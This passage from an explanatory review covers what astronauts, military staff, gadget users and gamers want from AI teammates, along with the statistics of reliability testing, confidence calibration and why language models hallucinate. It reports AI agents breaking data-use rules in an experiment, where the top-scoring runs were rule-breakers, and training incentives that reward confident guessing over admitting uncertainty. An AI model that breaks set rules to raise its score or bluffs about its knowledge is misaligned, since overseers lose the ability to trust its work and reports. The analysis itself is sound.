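| A history of good performance | 2 | Acting without a human | 1 |
| Signalling that a problem is beyond its limits | 2 | Faulty information | 1 |
| Knowing how its developers trained it | 1 | Bias | 1 |

Understanding the decision logic was the most common answer, but it led a good track record by only one person, so the two could have tied if one respondent had worded an answer differently. The researchers also grouped it with several related answers, including those about data, training and explanations. Together, these answers are stronger evidence that these people wanted to understand the system in some way.

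A feature that few people mention may still matter to many. Only two of the 12 brought up a signal that a problem was beyond the system's limits, but when all 12 rated a list of features, a similar item, about a system that watches for conditions where it is likely to fail and warns its teammates, scored 4.25 out of 5. People answer an open question with what comes to mind first, while on a rating scale they can easily approve of good ideas that somebody else thought of, so the two results are easier to interpret together.

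Telling teammates about progress and changes scored highest (4.67), followed by accepting guidance as priorities change (4.50). Following a chain of command scored 4.25. Respondents most often disagreed that people and AI systems should have interchangeable roles, although every point on the scale drew at least one response. In the comments, one respondent insisted on a human "in the loop", who must approve an action before it happens, rather than a human "on the loop", who only watches the system and can step in. This respondent wanted a human component in every decision that involved weapons or navigation or could lead to injury. Another thought that the chain of command should not constrain an AI system as long as the system was not fully automatic.

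These people knew command work well but had little or no experience of AI teammates. They had mostly used automation in things like car safety systems, computer games and recommendation software. They were also rating features for a research simulation, and might accept different ones in a real operation. All of them worked for the company asking the questions.

In a second report under the same title, McCarthy, Asiala and colleagues (2023) put similar questions to academic and government researchers who study such teams. Of the 19 they invited, 11 answered some of the survey and eight finished it. Two said explanations were critical, two said they were important, and two thought they were desirable but not essential. One of the last two pointed out that the AI systems then in use could not explain themselves.

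The researchers' answers about human-likeness were less consistent. When asked to describe an ideal AI teammate, one respondent wanted it to be similar to human teammates and another wanted it to communicate like a human. But the statement that people must perceive AI teammates as "cognitively similar" to themselves was rated 3.00 out of 5, the lowest score of any agent feature. The published average and spread would fit four neutral answers and one at each of the other points on the scale, which is a lack of agreement rather than a rejection. McCarthy and colleagues reported being surprised by the mismatch.

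### What users of everyday technology value

Blaha and Morris, with colleagues at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, ran a much larger survey, which they describe in *Can Machine Learning be a Good Teammate?* (2023). More than 1,100 users of commercial smart technology thought of a device they knew and rated, from 1 to 7, how important each of 116 characteristics was for it to be a good teammate.

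Nobody can make much sense of 116 separate averages, so the researchers used factor analysis, which looks for ratings that rise and fall together. If people who give a high score to "performs their tasks reliably" also tend to give one to "understands the tasks", and people who score one lower score the other lower, both items probably reflect the same underlying concern. The analysis finds such clusters, and researchers name them after reading the items. The survey produced seven. From most to least important, they were:

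1. being reliable, competent and communicative
2. having common goals
3. helping the user to think
4. being predictable
5. sharing the work
6. being transparent
7. building a human-like relationship

The first had a median rating of 5.90 and the last 4.47, which is still above the middle of the scale. The relationship cluster also accounted for the second-largest share of the variation in the ratings, which means that ratings of many of its items moved together, not that people considered them important. People who valued this cluster more were also more likely to see their device as a teammate than as a tool.

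The cluster names can be misleading. The relationship cluster includes "looks and feels like a human", but also "helps me understand how they behave", which sounds more like transparency. The predictability cluster includes knowing what a teammate intends to do before it acts, which many engineers would count as transparency. Users may therefore have wanted to see what a system was doing more than transparency's sixth-place ranking suggests.

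Even so, transparency came surprisingly low, given that understanding the system's logic came first among the military respondents and most of the NASA respondents wanted full explanations. The stakes may be part of the reason. An officer who has to answer for an attack, or an astronaut about to shut down a cooling loop, needs an explanation more than someone whose speaker plays the wrong song and who can just ask again. The surveys also asked different questions, so this is only a likely explanation.

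Blaha and Morris worry about what might happen if designers simply built all these qualities into a system. They cite a 1995 experiment in which people who thought their results depended on a computer conformed to it more, became more open to its influence and rated its information more highly. People could therefore trust a system that feels like a good teammate more than its abilities justify.

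### What game players expect

Many people have fought or explored alongside software in online games. McNeese, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *'An Ideal Human'*, surveyed 213 people about AI teammates in multiplayer games and interviewed 20. Participants had mixed feelings about such teammates, but their attitudes towards working with them in future were mostly positive. They expected an AI teammate to be good at the game, share their understanding of what was going on, be able to communicate, and behave and perform like a human.

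*Trustworthy Human Computation* (2022) notes that the players often saw AI as a tool. *The Participation Game* (2023), describing what appears to be the same research, reports that players would choose an AI teammate over an unknown human if it could help them win, and that they expected much the same of both. That comparison makes sense in a game, where people often play with strangers, but an astronaut would compare an AI with people she has trained beside for years, as the instructor pointed out when he talked about spacewalks.

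### Which roles people can imagine for AI

Siemon (2022), in *Elaborating Team Roles for Artificial Intelligence-based Teammates in Human-AI Collaboration*, had the largest sample of all. Between November 2019 and January 2020, 2,582 people answered his questionnaire on a Chinese survey website, and he kept 1,358 responses after removing faulty ones. More than half of these respondents were between 18 and 24. They imagined working with an AI teammate free of the technical limits of the time and responded to 58 statements about what it might do. Siemon used factor analysis to reduce the statements to 12, in four groups of three, and named a role for each group.

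- A coordinator persuades people to act, makes useful contacts and can take over the leadership of the team.
- A creator looks for new ideas and solutions.
- A perfectionist completes tasks in great detail.
- A doer pushes for practical action so that the team wastes no time.

Siemon calls these desired roles, but the survey is weak evidence of desire. Its statements describe what an AI teammate "might" do, so a person could agree that an AI might take over a team and still hate the idea. Factor analysis shows that people who agreed with one statement about coordination tended to agree with the others, which would also be true if half the respondents agreed with all of these statements and half disagreed. The coordinator is therefore a consistent idea of what an AI could be, but the result doesn't show that people want to be led by one.

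To test the roles, Siemon interviewed nine German men who managed teams or worked on AI, for an average of 80 minutes each in early 2021. He had approached 21 people, and 12 declined. He used software to help sort their remarks into 38 categories. Most of the nine saw AI simply as a tool until the interviewer asked them to set aside existing systems, so much of what they said after that was about hypothetical AI.

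The interviewees stressed social and emotional intelligence for all four roles. They said an AI that leads people has to notice conflict and motivate discouraged colleagues, although one doubted that anybody could program the emotional part. They expected AI to be good at factual arguments, careful repetitive work and treating people even-handedly. They also thought people might leave the work to a very powerful AI teammate, and that one that kept stepping outside its role would disrupt the team.

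### What newer studies change

Siemon collected his survey data almost three years before the public release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and McNeese and colleagues published in 2021. Blaha and Morris wrote just as ChatGPT was making headlines. For many of the people in these surveys, "AI" probably meant a voice assistant that misheard them or a clumsy character in a game. The fluent conversation people hoped for then is now ordinary, so a survey today might find that they take it for granted and worry more about whether the answers are true. The spaceflight interviewees had used ChatGPT or similar programs and still asked for reliability, which suggests that better conversation has not satisfied this most basic wish.

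Newer work has also weakened a 2021 finding that people preferred game partners that followed fixed rules to partners that had learned to play by themselves, whose moves were harder to follow. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) describes a trial with 241 people of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give one another limited clues. Each participant played four games with each of two AI partners, earning more money for better scores, and rated each partner's performance and teamwork before comparing the two. Partners trained with off-belief learning, a method that discourages private conventions a newcomer could not work out, received some of the highest ratings.

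The trial showed that a learned system need not be an unpleasant partner if its developers train it to play in a way that people can follow. Participants judged partners they had just played with for money, whereas the surveys asked people to imagine one. But a card game lasts only a few minutes, and a mistake costs at most a few dollars.

In *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 104 studies of teams of people and AI published between 2015 and 2025. They found that research had shifted since 2020 from demonstrations in controlled settings towards applied uses, with aviation, defence, emergency response and healthcare all well represented. The studies most often examined performance, followed by trust and then explanations and transparency. They conclude that these teams work best when people can form accurate expectations of the AI and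 adjust how much they delegate to it, and when information about the system helps them without adding to their work. They did not grade the quality of individual studies, so the review is a better guide to what researchers have studied than to how strong the evidence is.

The aviation studies in the review cover topics such as autonomy, communication and trust, and the healthcare studies include work on decision-making, ethics and explanations. A study of how pilots or doctors perform with a system can show what helps them, but it does not necessarily measure what they want. The two forced-choice surveys described earlier did measure preferences, and in both the public wanted to keep a clinician involved. This resembles the astronauts' wish for human authority, but it comes from people who receive care rather than those who would use the software at work.

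### Where the groups agree and where they differ

All the groups wanted competent performance in some form, and it came first even among users of household gadgets, who had little to lose. Communication was nearly as common a wish, but the groups meant different things by it. For example, the military respondents wanted progress reports, and some of the spaceflight experts wanted short answers.

Human control was prominent in spaceflight and the military but did not form its own cluster in the survey of everyday users. The owner of a smart speaker can always unplug it, and people may only think to ask for control where they could lose it or would have to answer for the consequences.

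Human-likeness divided the groups most, partly because the term covers several things. Game players expected human-like behaviour and performance from a partner. Siemon's interviewees wanted an AI that could understand feelings, but they were discussing one that might lead a team. The spaceflight experts were discussing an assistant for checklists and repairs, and they mostly objected to simulated emotion and personality. A person could consistently want an AI that coordinates like a good human teammate but never fakes concern for her. That would also fit the National Academies committee's warning against human-like features.

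The table compares five of the groups. "Not reported" means that the published results do not mention the quality, though the group may still have wanted it.

| Quality | Spaceflight experts (15) | Military respondents (12) | Smart-technology users (over 1,100) | Game players (213 surveyed, 20 interviewed) | Team and AI experts (9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable, competent work | Essential | Good track record builds trust | Most important cluster | Skill at the game | Careful, thorough work |
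| Predictability | Unexpected behaviour rules out critical tasks | Erratic actions and surprises damage trust | Fourth of seven | Not reported | Should keep to its role |
| Explanations and openness | In the guidelines, with little direct quotation | Most cited source of trust, by three people | Sixth of seven | Shared understanding | Not reported |
| Admitting its limits | Confidence levels, in the guidelines | Rated 4.25 out of 5 | No separate cluster | Not reported | Not reported |
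| Communication | Adjustable style, speech with visuals | Progress reports, rated 4.67 out of 5 | Part of the top cluster | Expected | Factual discussion, with social skill |
| Human control | Local control, and override in the guidelines | Accepts guidance, follows chain of command | No separate cluster | Not reported | Doubts about AI leading people |
| Working offline | Essential far from Earth | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
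| Human-likeness | Most preferred a neutral assistant | One person wanted it; most common view was against interchangeable roles | Least important cluster | Human-like behaviour expected | Social and emotional intelligence wanted |

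## Reliability and predictable behaviour

All these groups wanted an AI system to do its job well, and several also disliked surprises. These preferences concern two different qualities, reliability and predictability. Reliability is how often the system does its task correctly. Predictability is how well a crew can foresee what it will do, whether or not it is right. A carbon dioxide sensor that always reads 10% low is predictable but wrong, and a crew that knows about the error can correct for it. A route planner that nearly always finds a good path, but often one that nobody expected, is reliable but unpredictable. The crew might interrupt a good manoeuvre because they think the planner has failed.

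Suppose that two assistants each get 90% of jobs right. One fails on every job that involves the cooling loops and on nothing else, while the other fails at random. Asking the random one three times and taking the majority answer would raise its reliability to about 97% (0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1). Asking the consistent one again would produce the same wrong answer, but a crew that had trained with it could keep it away from the cooling loops, and it would get every other job right. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument about AI agents, which are language models connected to tools to carry out tasks in several steps.

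Real systems also differ in how consistently they perform. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of AI models on office software, describes an expense-claims task on which one model, Doubao, scored 0.10 on all three attempts. Another, Qwen, scored 0.80 on its first attempt and 0.10 on its third. Doubao's consistently low scores are easier to plan around, because an office could simply avoid giving it expense claims.

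### What "99% error-free" allows

Most of Anderson's respondents wanted AI to be at least 99% error-free in the more dangerous scenarios. If a system makes 100 decisions a day and has a 99% chance of getting each one right, it makes one error a day on average. The chance of a day with no errors is 0.99^100, or about 37%. With 99.9% reliability, it would make an error about every ten days. It would need to be right about 99.9998% of the time to have a 90% chance of getting through 500 days without an error.

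These calculations treat the decisions as independent, but errors often cluster because one faulty sensor or misunderstood instruction can spoil many decisions in a row. A system that made ten errors on one day in ten and none on the other nine would still average one a day. The crew would be more likely to notice a cluster, though ten errors in the same direction could do more damage than ten scattered ones.

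The percentage also means little until someone defines what counts as a decision. Software that adjusts a valve every second makes 86,400 decisions a day, of which 864 would be wrong at 99% reliability. Most of these errors might do no harm, since the software would correct them a second later. At the same reliability, a medical assistant that diagnoses one illness a month would make about 16 diagnoses in 500 days, with an 85% chance of getting them all right, but one wrong diagnosis could kill somebody.

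### How many tests it takes

If a system has a probability p of passing each trial, and the trials are independent, its chance of passing n trials in a row is pⁿ. To show that its reliability is at least R with 95% confidence, engineers need enough trials that a system with reliability below R would have less than a 5% chance of passing them all. This gives:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(R)

Showing with 95% confidence that a system is at least 99% reliable takes 299 trials without a failure, and showing 99.9% reliability takes 2,995. The number of failure-free trials needed is roughly three divided by the allowed failure rate. If one trial fails, the 99% requirement rises from 299 trials to 473.

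A system that is 99% reliable has only a 5% chance of passing all 299 trials. Even one that is 99.9% reliable would pass only about 74% of the time. Developers therefore need a system considerably more reliable than the standard requires to be confident of passing.

The formula becomes impractical for the strictest standards. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Showing this by trials alone would take about three billion hours without such an error, or some 342,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Engineers also have to use other evidence, such as analysis of the design and how it could fail.

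The formula also assumes that the trials resemble the mission. Testers who run 299 variations on a blocked valve learn very little about how the system would handle a hull puncture. Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2022), in *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels*, point out that engineers cannot fully reproduce the radiation, gravity and dust of space on Earth. Testing in orbit is expensive, and a mistake there could cause a collision.

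A crew's own experience is even weaker evidence. If an assistant handled 50 training scenarios without a failure, the same formula would show only that it was at least about 94% reliable.

### Freezing, bounding and joint training

Some of Anderson's respondents proposed ways to make AI more dependable. One observed that AI systems usually keep changing in response to human feedback, and argued that those used in spaceflight should not. If engineers freeze the flight version, it stays identical to the one on the ground, which controllers can use to check scenarios and run simulations. Freezing also keeps the test results relevant, because 299 successful trials of one version are weak evidence about the next.

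Engineers would have to keep the system's instructions, documents, tools and settings unchanged, as well as the model itself. This is impossible for anyone who uses a model on a company's servers. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) note in *Identical Runs, Different Results* that the software behind such a model can change at any time, even if its name stays the same. A model on a spacecraft's own computer avoids this problem.

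Even a frozen model can give different answers to the same question. A computer's rounding errors depend on the order in which it adds numbers, and that order can change with the number of requests it is processing. A tiny difference may change one word of an answer, and everything the model writes afterwards depends on that word. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) reports that a widely used program for running open models cannot exactly reproduce a run when it processes requests in batches, even with the same random seed. Answers might vary less on a spacecraft computer that handles one request at a time, though engineers would need to check this.

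Another NASA respondent wanted limits on the actions that AI can take, so that people could correct behaviour nobody had anticipated. Written rules are not enough to set those limits. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka had AI agents improve a program that predicted flight delays, with rules about which data it could use. In the main part of the experiment, 10 of 312 runs produced a program that broke the rules. These included the seven highest-scoring runs, so anyone choosing by score alone would have picked a program that broke the rules.

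A separate piece of software can enforce a limit whatever the AI decides. Hobbs and colleagues describe how the Mars rover Curiosity checks its own condition eight times a second as it drives and stops if, for example, it tilts too far. This works because a rover can usually stop safely and wait for instructions. Life support cannot stop, so its designers would need to give it a safe backup to switch to.

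The same respondent thought that crews should train with the AI in many scenarios to learn how it works. Another wanted clear procedures for working without it, in case a micrometeorite destroyed the computer and all its backups. Training can start with the AI choosing actions but not carrying them out, so people can check its judgement at little risk. Hobbs and colleagues report that operators took roughly this approach with AEGIS, which chooses scientific targets for Mars rovers. They let it carry out more and more of the planning steps before they allowed it to act on the result.

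Training helps a crew predict the system's behaviour as well as judge its reliability. Fifty scenarios may be too few to prove much about rare failures, but they could be enough for a crew to learn that an assistant tends to misread one kind of alarm.

### What freezing costs

A frozen system goes out of date as conditions change. *Towards a Reliable Offline Personal AI Assistant for Long Duration Spaceflight* (Bensch, Bensch and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an astronaut on a spacewalk who asks how to repair a component. If the model's training data does not include the latest procedure, it may invent plausible steps, such as using an unsuitable tool. On a long mission, the crew's repairs would also gradually make the spacecraft differ from its manuals.

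The flight-delay experiment gives some idea of how much performance can fade. The agents trained their programs on data from 2005 and tuned them on data from 2006. When the researchers tested the finished programs on flights from 2007, the programs kept only a third of their improvement over the original, because part of what they had learned was specific to one year. The programs were small statistical models, so the figure does not carry over to an astronaut's assistant.

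One remedy is to freeze the model and update only the documents it looks up. The 2024 spaceflight paper proposes adding live data from the spacecraft to those documents. But a new document can still change the system's answers, so engineers would have to test the model and documents together again.

Anderson expects an onboard AI to keep learning and receiving updates, which is the opposite of what her respondent proposed. She recommends that it run a fixed set of tests on itself at intervals, such as weekly, monthly or after each update. This would catch the loss of any skill the tests covered. A safer compromise would be for the ground team to test each update on its own copy first, and for the crew to install it only if it passed. The system would then stay the same between updates, and the crew could keep the old version in case the new one behaved badly.

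### Graded assurance

Anderson's respondents wanted higher reliability in more dangerous situations, so she recommends graded assurance, which means making tests stricter as the consequences of failure become more serious. Thousands of trials may be worthwhile for software that controls oxygen but would be a waste for software that drafts reports.

Engineers usually assess risk by combining how likely a failure is with how bad it would be. In the US military's risk matrix, which Hobbs and colleagues reproduce, a failure with a "remote" probability is a low risk if the harm would be negligible, but a serious one if it could kill somebody. NASA uses a similar matrix, but its lowest probability band covers everything up to 20%. A system that fails one time in ten and one that fails one time in a million would both fall into that band, so NASA would need a finer scale to set standards for AI.

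The table shows how a space agency might apply graded assurance. The reliability targets are only illustrations, and the last column comes from the formula for 95% confidence.

| Task | Possible result of an error | Illustrative target | Trials without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a daily report | Somebody has to correct it | 90% | 29 |
| Checking equipment | A fault goes unnoticed until the next check | 99% | 299 |
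| Advising on a scrubber repair | Damage to the main scrubber | 99.9% | 2,995 |
| Sealing off a compartment unasked | A crew member is trapped or killed | 99.99% | 29,956 |

The grade should also depend on whether a person checks the result. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks but fails unpredictably at the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working alone. Checking only helps if the person has the time and knowledge to notice an error. Tasks can also affect one another. If an assistant miscounts spare filters in a routine inventory, the crew may plan their use of oxygen around filters that do not exist. An agency would have to grade the inventory by the most serious decision that relies on it.

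### Readiness levels for trusted autonomy

NASA has used technology readiness levels since the 1970s to describe how mature a space technology is, now on a scale from 1 to 9. A group from NASA, the US Space Force and the National Reconnaissance Office, which operates American spy satellites, adapted the idea for autonomous systems. Its Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels have two scales, one for the technology and one for people's trust in it.

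| Level | Readiness of the technology | Readiness of trust |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An idea with some known risks, but no code | The designer accepts the expected performance |
| 2 | Works in simplified simulations | The designer understands its performance |
| 3 | Core functions work in basic simulations | A tester accepts and understands it |
| 4 | Tests in a few scenarios show how reliable and safe it is | A tester does so in varied conditions, including ones that could cause errors |
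| 5 | Runs in real time with highly realistic inputs | An operator accepts and understands it in simulation |
| 6 | Meets the qualification criteria on relevant hardware | An operator does so in a relevant environment |
| 7 | A prototype works in space or somewhere very similar | An operator does so in real operations |
| 8 | Passes all formal tests, including plausible emergencies | An operator does so in varied conditions, including ones known to cause errors |
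| 9 | Has succeeded on missions in several programmes | The whole community of operators accepts and understands it |

Hobbs and colleagues illustrate the scale with a neural network that learns to dock one satellite with another. At level 2, it steers a single point in a simplified simulation. By level 5, it controls a ground-based stand-in for the spacecraft, and operators can see the reasons for its decisions. At level 7, it flies on a real satellite but practises docking with a simulated one, so there is no physical target to collide with.

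Two scales make it easier to see when an organisation's trust is badly calibrated, for example when operators fully accept a docking system that has only worked in basic simulations. But the levels include no reliability figures, so a system can reach level 8 by passing "all necessary formal tests" without anyone outside the project knowing how strict those tests were. The software requirements are also inconsistent. Level 7 requires that early prototypes exist, in the same wording as level 3, although level 6 already requires code that meets flight standards. The first Mars crews cannot have a system at the top level, because that level requires success on several programmes of the same kind and no crewed Mars mission has flown.

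### How consistent current systems are

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much AI agents vary by running each one ten times on the same 500 software problems, for 60,000 runs in all. Each agent's best and worst total scores were between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points apart. Results varied even at a temperature of 0, which is meant to make a model always choose its most likely next word.

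The differences were larger for individual problems. An agent based on the model DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of problems on an average attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times. If it had a 34.4% chance on every problem, it would have solved only about 0.5% of them all five times. So it solved some problems reliably and others only some of the time. A stronger agent, based on Devstral-2, solved 63.5% on an average attempt and 49.1% all five times.

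Other tests give similar results. *WatchPoint* (2026) tests AI on building websites. Across two runs at temperature 0, 11.5% of one model's tasks and 12.7% of another's changed between pass and fail. *Unsatz* (2026) tested agents on scientific discovery in simulated worlds. When two of the agents made a second attempt, they succeeded 70% of the time in worlds they had solved the first time and 6% of the time in worlds they had failed, so a failure predicted the next result more reliably than a success did.

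Average scores can hide this variation. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), GPT-5.4's overall score had a standard deviation of only 1.2 points across three complete runs. But the total stays the same if 60 of 1,000 tasks go from fail to pass and another 60 go from pass to fail. A stable average helps somebody choose a model, but an astronaut needs to know whether the model will get a particular repair right.

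Simple tasks tend to produce steadier results. *ARIA* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to test the screens and menus in cars, and ran each of six test scenarios five times. Three scenarios, including switching Bluetooth on and off, gave the same result every time. The most complex, which required going through several menus, produced every possible outcome. The verdicts the system reached were consistent, though, and most of the variation came from runs that ended without one. A crew would probably find a missing answer easier to handle than two conflicting ones, except in an emergency.

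Greater accuracy alone may not make models reliable. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general research tasks and 26 customer service tasks, running each task five times. They scored consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the score measures predictability, not skill. Accuracy rose steadily over the period, but overall reliability, which combined consistency with other measures, improved only slightly.

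Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models know more ways to approach a problem. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) instead found that more capable models varied less on a programming task. But it compared slightly different set-ups rather than only identical runs, so the two findings are hard to compare directly.

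Rabanser and colleagues also gave the agents five rewordings of each task. Most leading models handled the rewordings well in the customer service tasks, but several did much worse in the research tasks. The researchers suggest that the customer service software allowed only a few valid actions, which limited the harm a misunderstanding could do. Surprisingly, most models recovered well when tools failed or returned errors. An astronaut in an emergency is unlikely to phrase a request exactly as she did in training, so a crew should practise with hurried and incomplete requests too.

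Reliability also depends on task length. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a given chance of success. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks these estimates, and METR (2026) recalculated them for 14 models on a larger set of tasks. In February 2026, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 14.5 hours at 50% success but 1 hour and 3 minutes at 80%, which is about 14 times shorter. METR has since lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%, so this ratio may have changed.

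Even an 80% success rate is far below what the NASA respondents wanted. METR fits a curve to each model's results, and extending the curve for Claude Opus 4.6 to a 99% success rate gives a task length of about nine seconds. This is an extrapolation, and the curve is unreliable so far from the data. The tasks are also mostly about software. Still, it suggests that a model that can often do a day's work unaided may be 99% reliable only on very short jobs, so a crew would do better to divide long tasks into steps and check each one.

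## Honesty about uncertainty and mistakes

An assistant that is right most of the time is far more useful if the crew can tell when it is likely to be wrong. One respondent to Anderson's survey thought that current AI fails badly at this. "It will confidently tell you lies," the respondent wrote, and when questioned "it will lie about its lying". A human crewmate who behaved like that would lose their place on the flight early in training.

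A liar knows the truth and hides it, but a language model can produce a false statement without intending to deceive. Researchers call a plausible falsehood of this kind a hallucination. An astronaut who opens the wrong valve because of a hallucination is in as much danger as one who was lied to, but the remedy is different. Appeals to conscience may work on a liar, whereas a model that hallucinates needs different training, better documents or an incentive to answer "I don't know". The lack of intent also helps explain the second half of the complaint, because a model generates its reply to "Is that true?" in the same way as it generated the original answer, so the reply can be just as wrong.

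Anderson's survey recorded what people wanted and did not measure how AI systems fail. She names hallucination as a gap for later research, including trials to measure how often it happens in realistic missions and whether an overloaded crew could spot it in time to step in.

### Whether improvement needs remorse

The same respondent argued that a crew can never trust AI absolutely. In their view, a socially normal person who makes a mistake feels bad and takes that as a reason to do better. An AI model might imitate this reaction but would never have it, so nobody could trust it to learn and improve.

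Even if the respondent is right that AI has no feelings, the conclusion follows only if improvement requires remorse, and engineers improve unfeeling machines all the time. If a diagnostic program confuses two kinds of pump failure, they can find the cause, change the program and test it on hundreds of similar failures to see whether the error rate falls. Remorse doesn't reliably improve people either, since a person can feel dreadful and still repeat the mistake, or hide it out of shame.

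Part of the argument still holds despite this reply. A crewmate who regrets misreading a gauge will probably look twice the next day without being told. A frozen model, which some of Anderson's respondents preferred, doesn't learn from its mistakes during the flight, so it will make the same one next week unless somebody notices the error, records it, and changes the model's documents or stops using it for that job. The respondent is therefore right to give no weight to an AI system's apology. A crew should look at how the system performs after the correction.

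### Confidence calibration

Confidence calibration is the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. The statistician A. P. Dawid explained the idea in 1982 using the example of a weather forecaster. If the forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain.

Suppose an assistant diagnoses 100 faults aboard a spacecraft, says each time that it is 90% sure, and gets 70 right. It is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Two standard formulas measure this kind of error.

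Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into groups, or bins, by stated confidence. It compares each group's average confidence with the share of answers that were right, then averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here N is the total number of answers, n_b is the number in group b, acc_b is the share of those answers that were right, and conf_b is their average stated confidence. All of the assistant's answers fall in one group, so its ECE is |0.70 − 0.90|, or 0.20.

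The Brier score looks at each answer separately:

Brier score = (1 / N) × Σ (p_i − o_i)²

Here p_i is the stated confidence in answer i, and o_i is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. A lower score is better. At a stated confidence of 0.9, each right answer adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each wrong one adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The average over 70 right and 30 wrong answers is 0.25. An assistant that claimed to be 50% sure of everything would get the same score.

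The table compares this assistant with two others that also get 70 diagnoses right.

| Assistant | Stated confidence | Right answers | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 90% for all 100 | 70 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Calibrated but uniform | 70% for all 100 | 70 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Calibrated and discriminating | 90% for 60, 40% for 40 | 54 and 16 | 0 | 0.15 |

The uniform assistant is perfectly calibrated, but a crew with time to check only 40 of its diagnoses would have to pick them at random and would find about 12 of the 30 errors. With the discriminating assistant, the crew could check the 40 doubtful diagnoses and find 24 of the errors. ECE is zero for both assistants, and only the Brier score differs between them.

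A low expected calibration error does not mean that a system is truthful. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) points out that a model could answer every question wrongly and still have a calibration error of zero if it stated 0% confidence each time.

Engineers would have to measure calibration before launch, because a crew would see too few cases to judge it. Suppose an assistant made one medical diagnosis a month and said each time that it was 90% sure, but had only a 70% chance of being right. Over 16 months, it would still have about a one in ten chance of getting at least 14 of 16 diagnoses right, which would make it look well calibrated.

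### Why language models state falsehoods confidently

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The researchers trace such answers to both main stages of a model's training.

In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to produce text that resembles a huge collection of writing. Some of what it learns follows patterns, such as spelling. Birthdays follow none, so a model that has not seen a particular birthday often enough cannot work it out, but it has seen plenty of sentences that give one. Kalai and colleagues prove that errors follow even if every sentence in the training text is true. They imagine a test made up half of true statements and half of random false ones, and use the model's own probabilities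 to sort them. If the model gives a statement more than a certain probability, it counts as true. They then show that:

err ≥ 2 × err_sort − V / E − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, and err_sort is the share of test statements that it sorts wrongly. V / E is the number of valid statements divided by the number of false ones, which is tiny for birthdays because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. δ measures how badly calibrated the model is, and pretraining tends to make it small. If V / E and δ are both close to zero, a model that sorts 10% of the statements wrongly will produce falsehoods at least 20% of the time.

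The error rate is simpler to estimate for arbitrary facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of items seen exactly once in a sample to estimate how much the sample had missed. Much of what a crew needs to know is similarly arbitrary. For example, the correct torque for a particular bolt may appear only in one revision of one manual.

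Besides getting arbitrary facts wrong, models repeat mistakes in their training text and do worse on questions unlike those they trained on. Some errors also come from how a model represents text. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" because models process text in chunks of several letters. A related model that spelled the word out step by step counted correctly.

Some researchers think hallucination is unavoidable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a 2024 proof that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program with a database and a calculator could answer the questions those tools cover and say "I don't know" to the rest. Both can be right, because a program that declines most questions states no falsehoods but doesn't supply all the true answers. The reply is more useful than the proof for a spacecraft,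 because engineers can make an assistant more truthful if they accept that it will answer fewer questions.

Developers could teach a model to admit uncertainty during post-training, the second stage, which turns the pretrained model into an assistant. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have an incentive to teach it to guess instead. Most tests of AI give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is only 20% sure gains 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by admitting ignorance, so guessing is always the better strategy. Of ten widely used tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but its instructions could still lead a grader to score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contained a hallucination.

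Developers also train models on people's ratings of their answers. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a model can earn more reward for making up a plausible answer than for admitting uncertainty. OpenAI's data on GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reproduce, are consistent with this. The model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after post-training.

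Three of the four researchers behind the 2025 paper worked at OpenAI, and blaming the tests spreads responsibility across the whole field, even though a developer can always train a more cautious model and accept a lower score. But guessing does raise a model's score, regardless of where the researchers worked. Giving a model documents to search reduces hallucinations but doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a model that finds nothing still scores better by guessing.

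### How well models know when they are wrong

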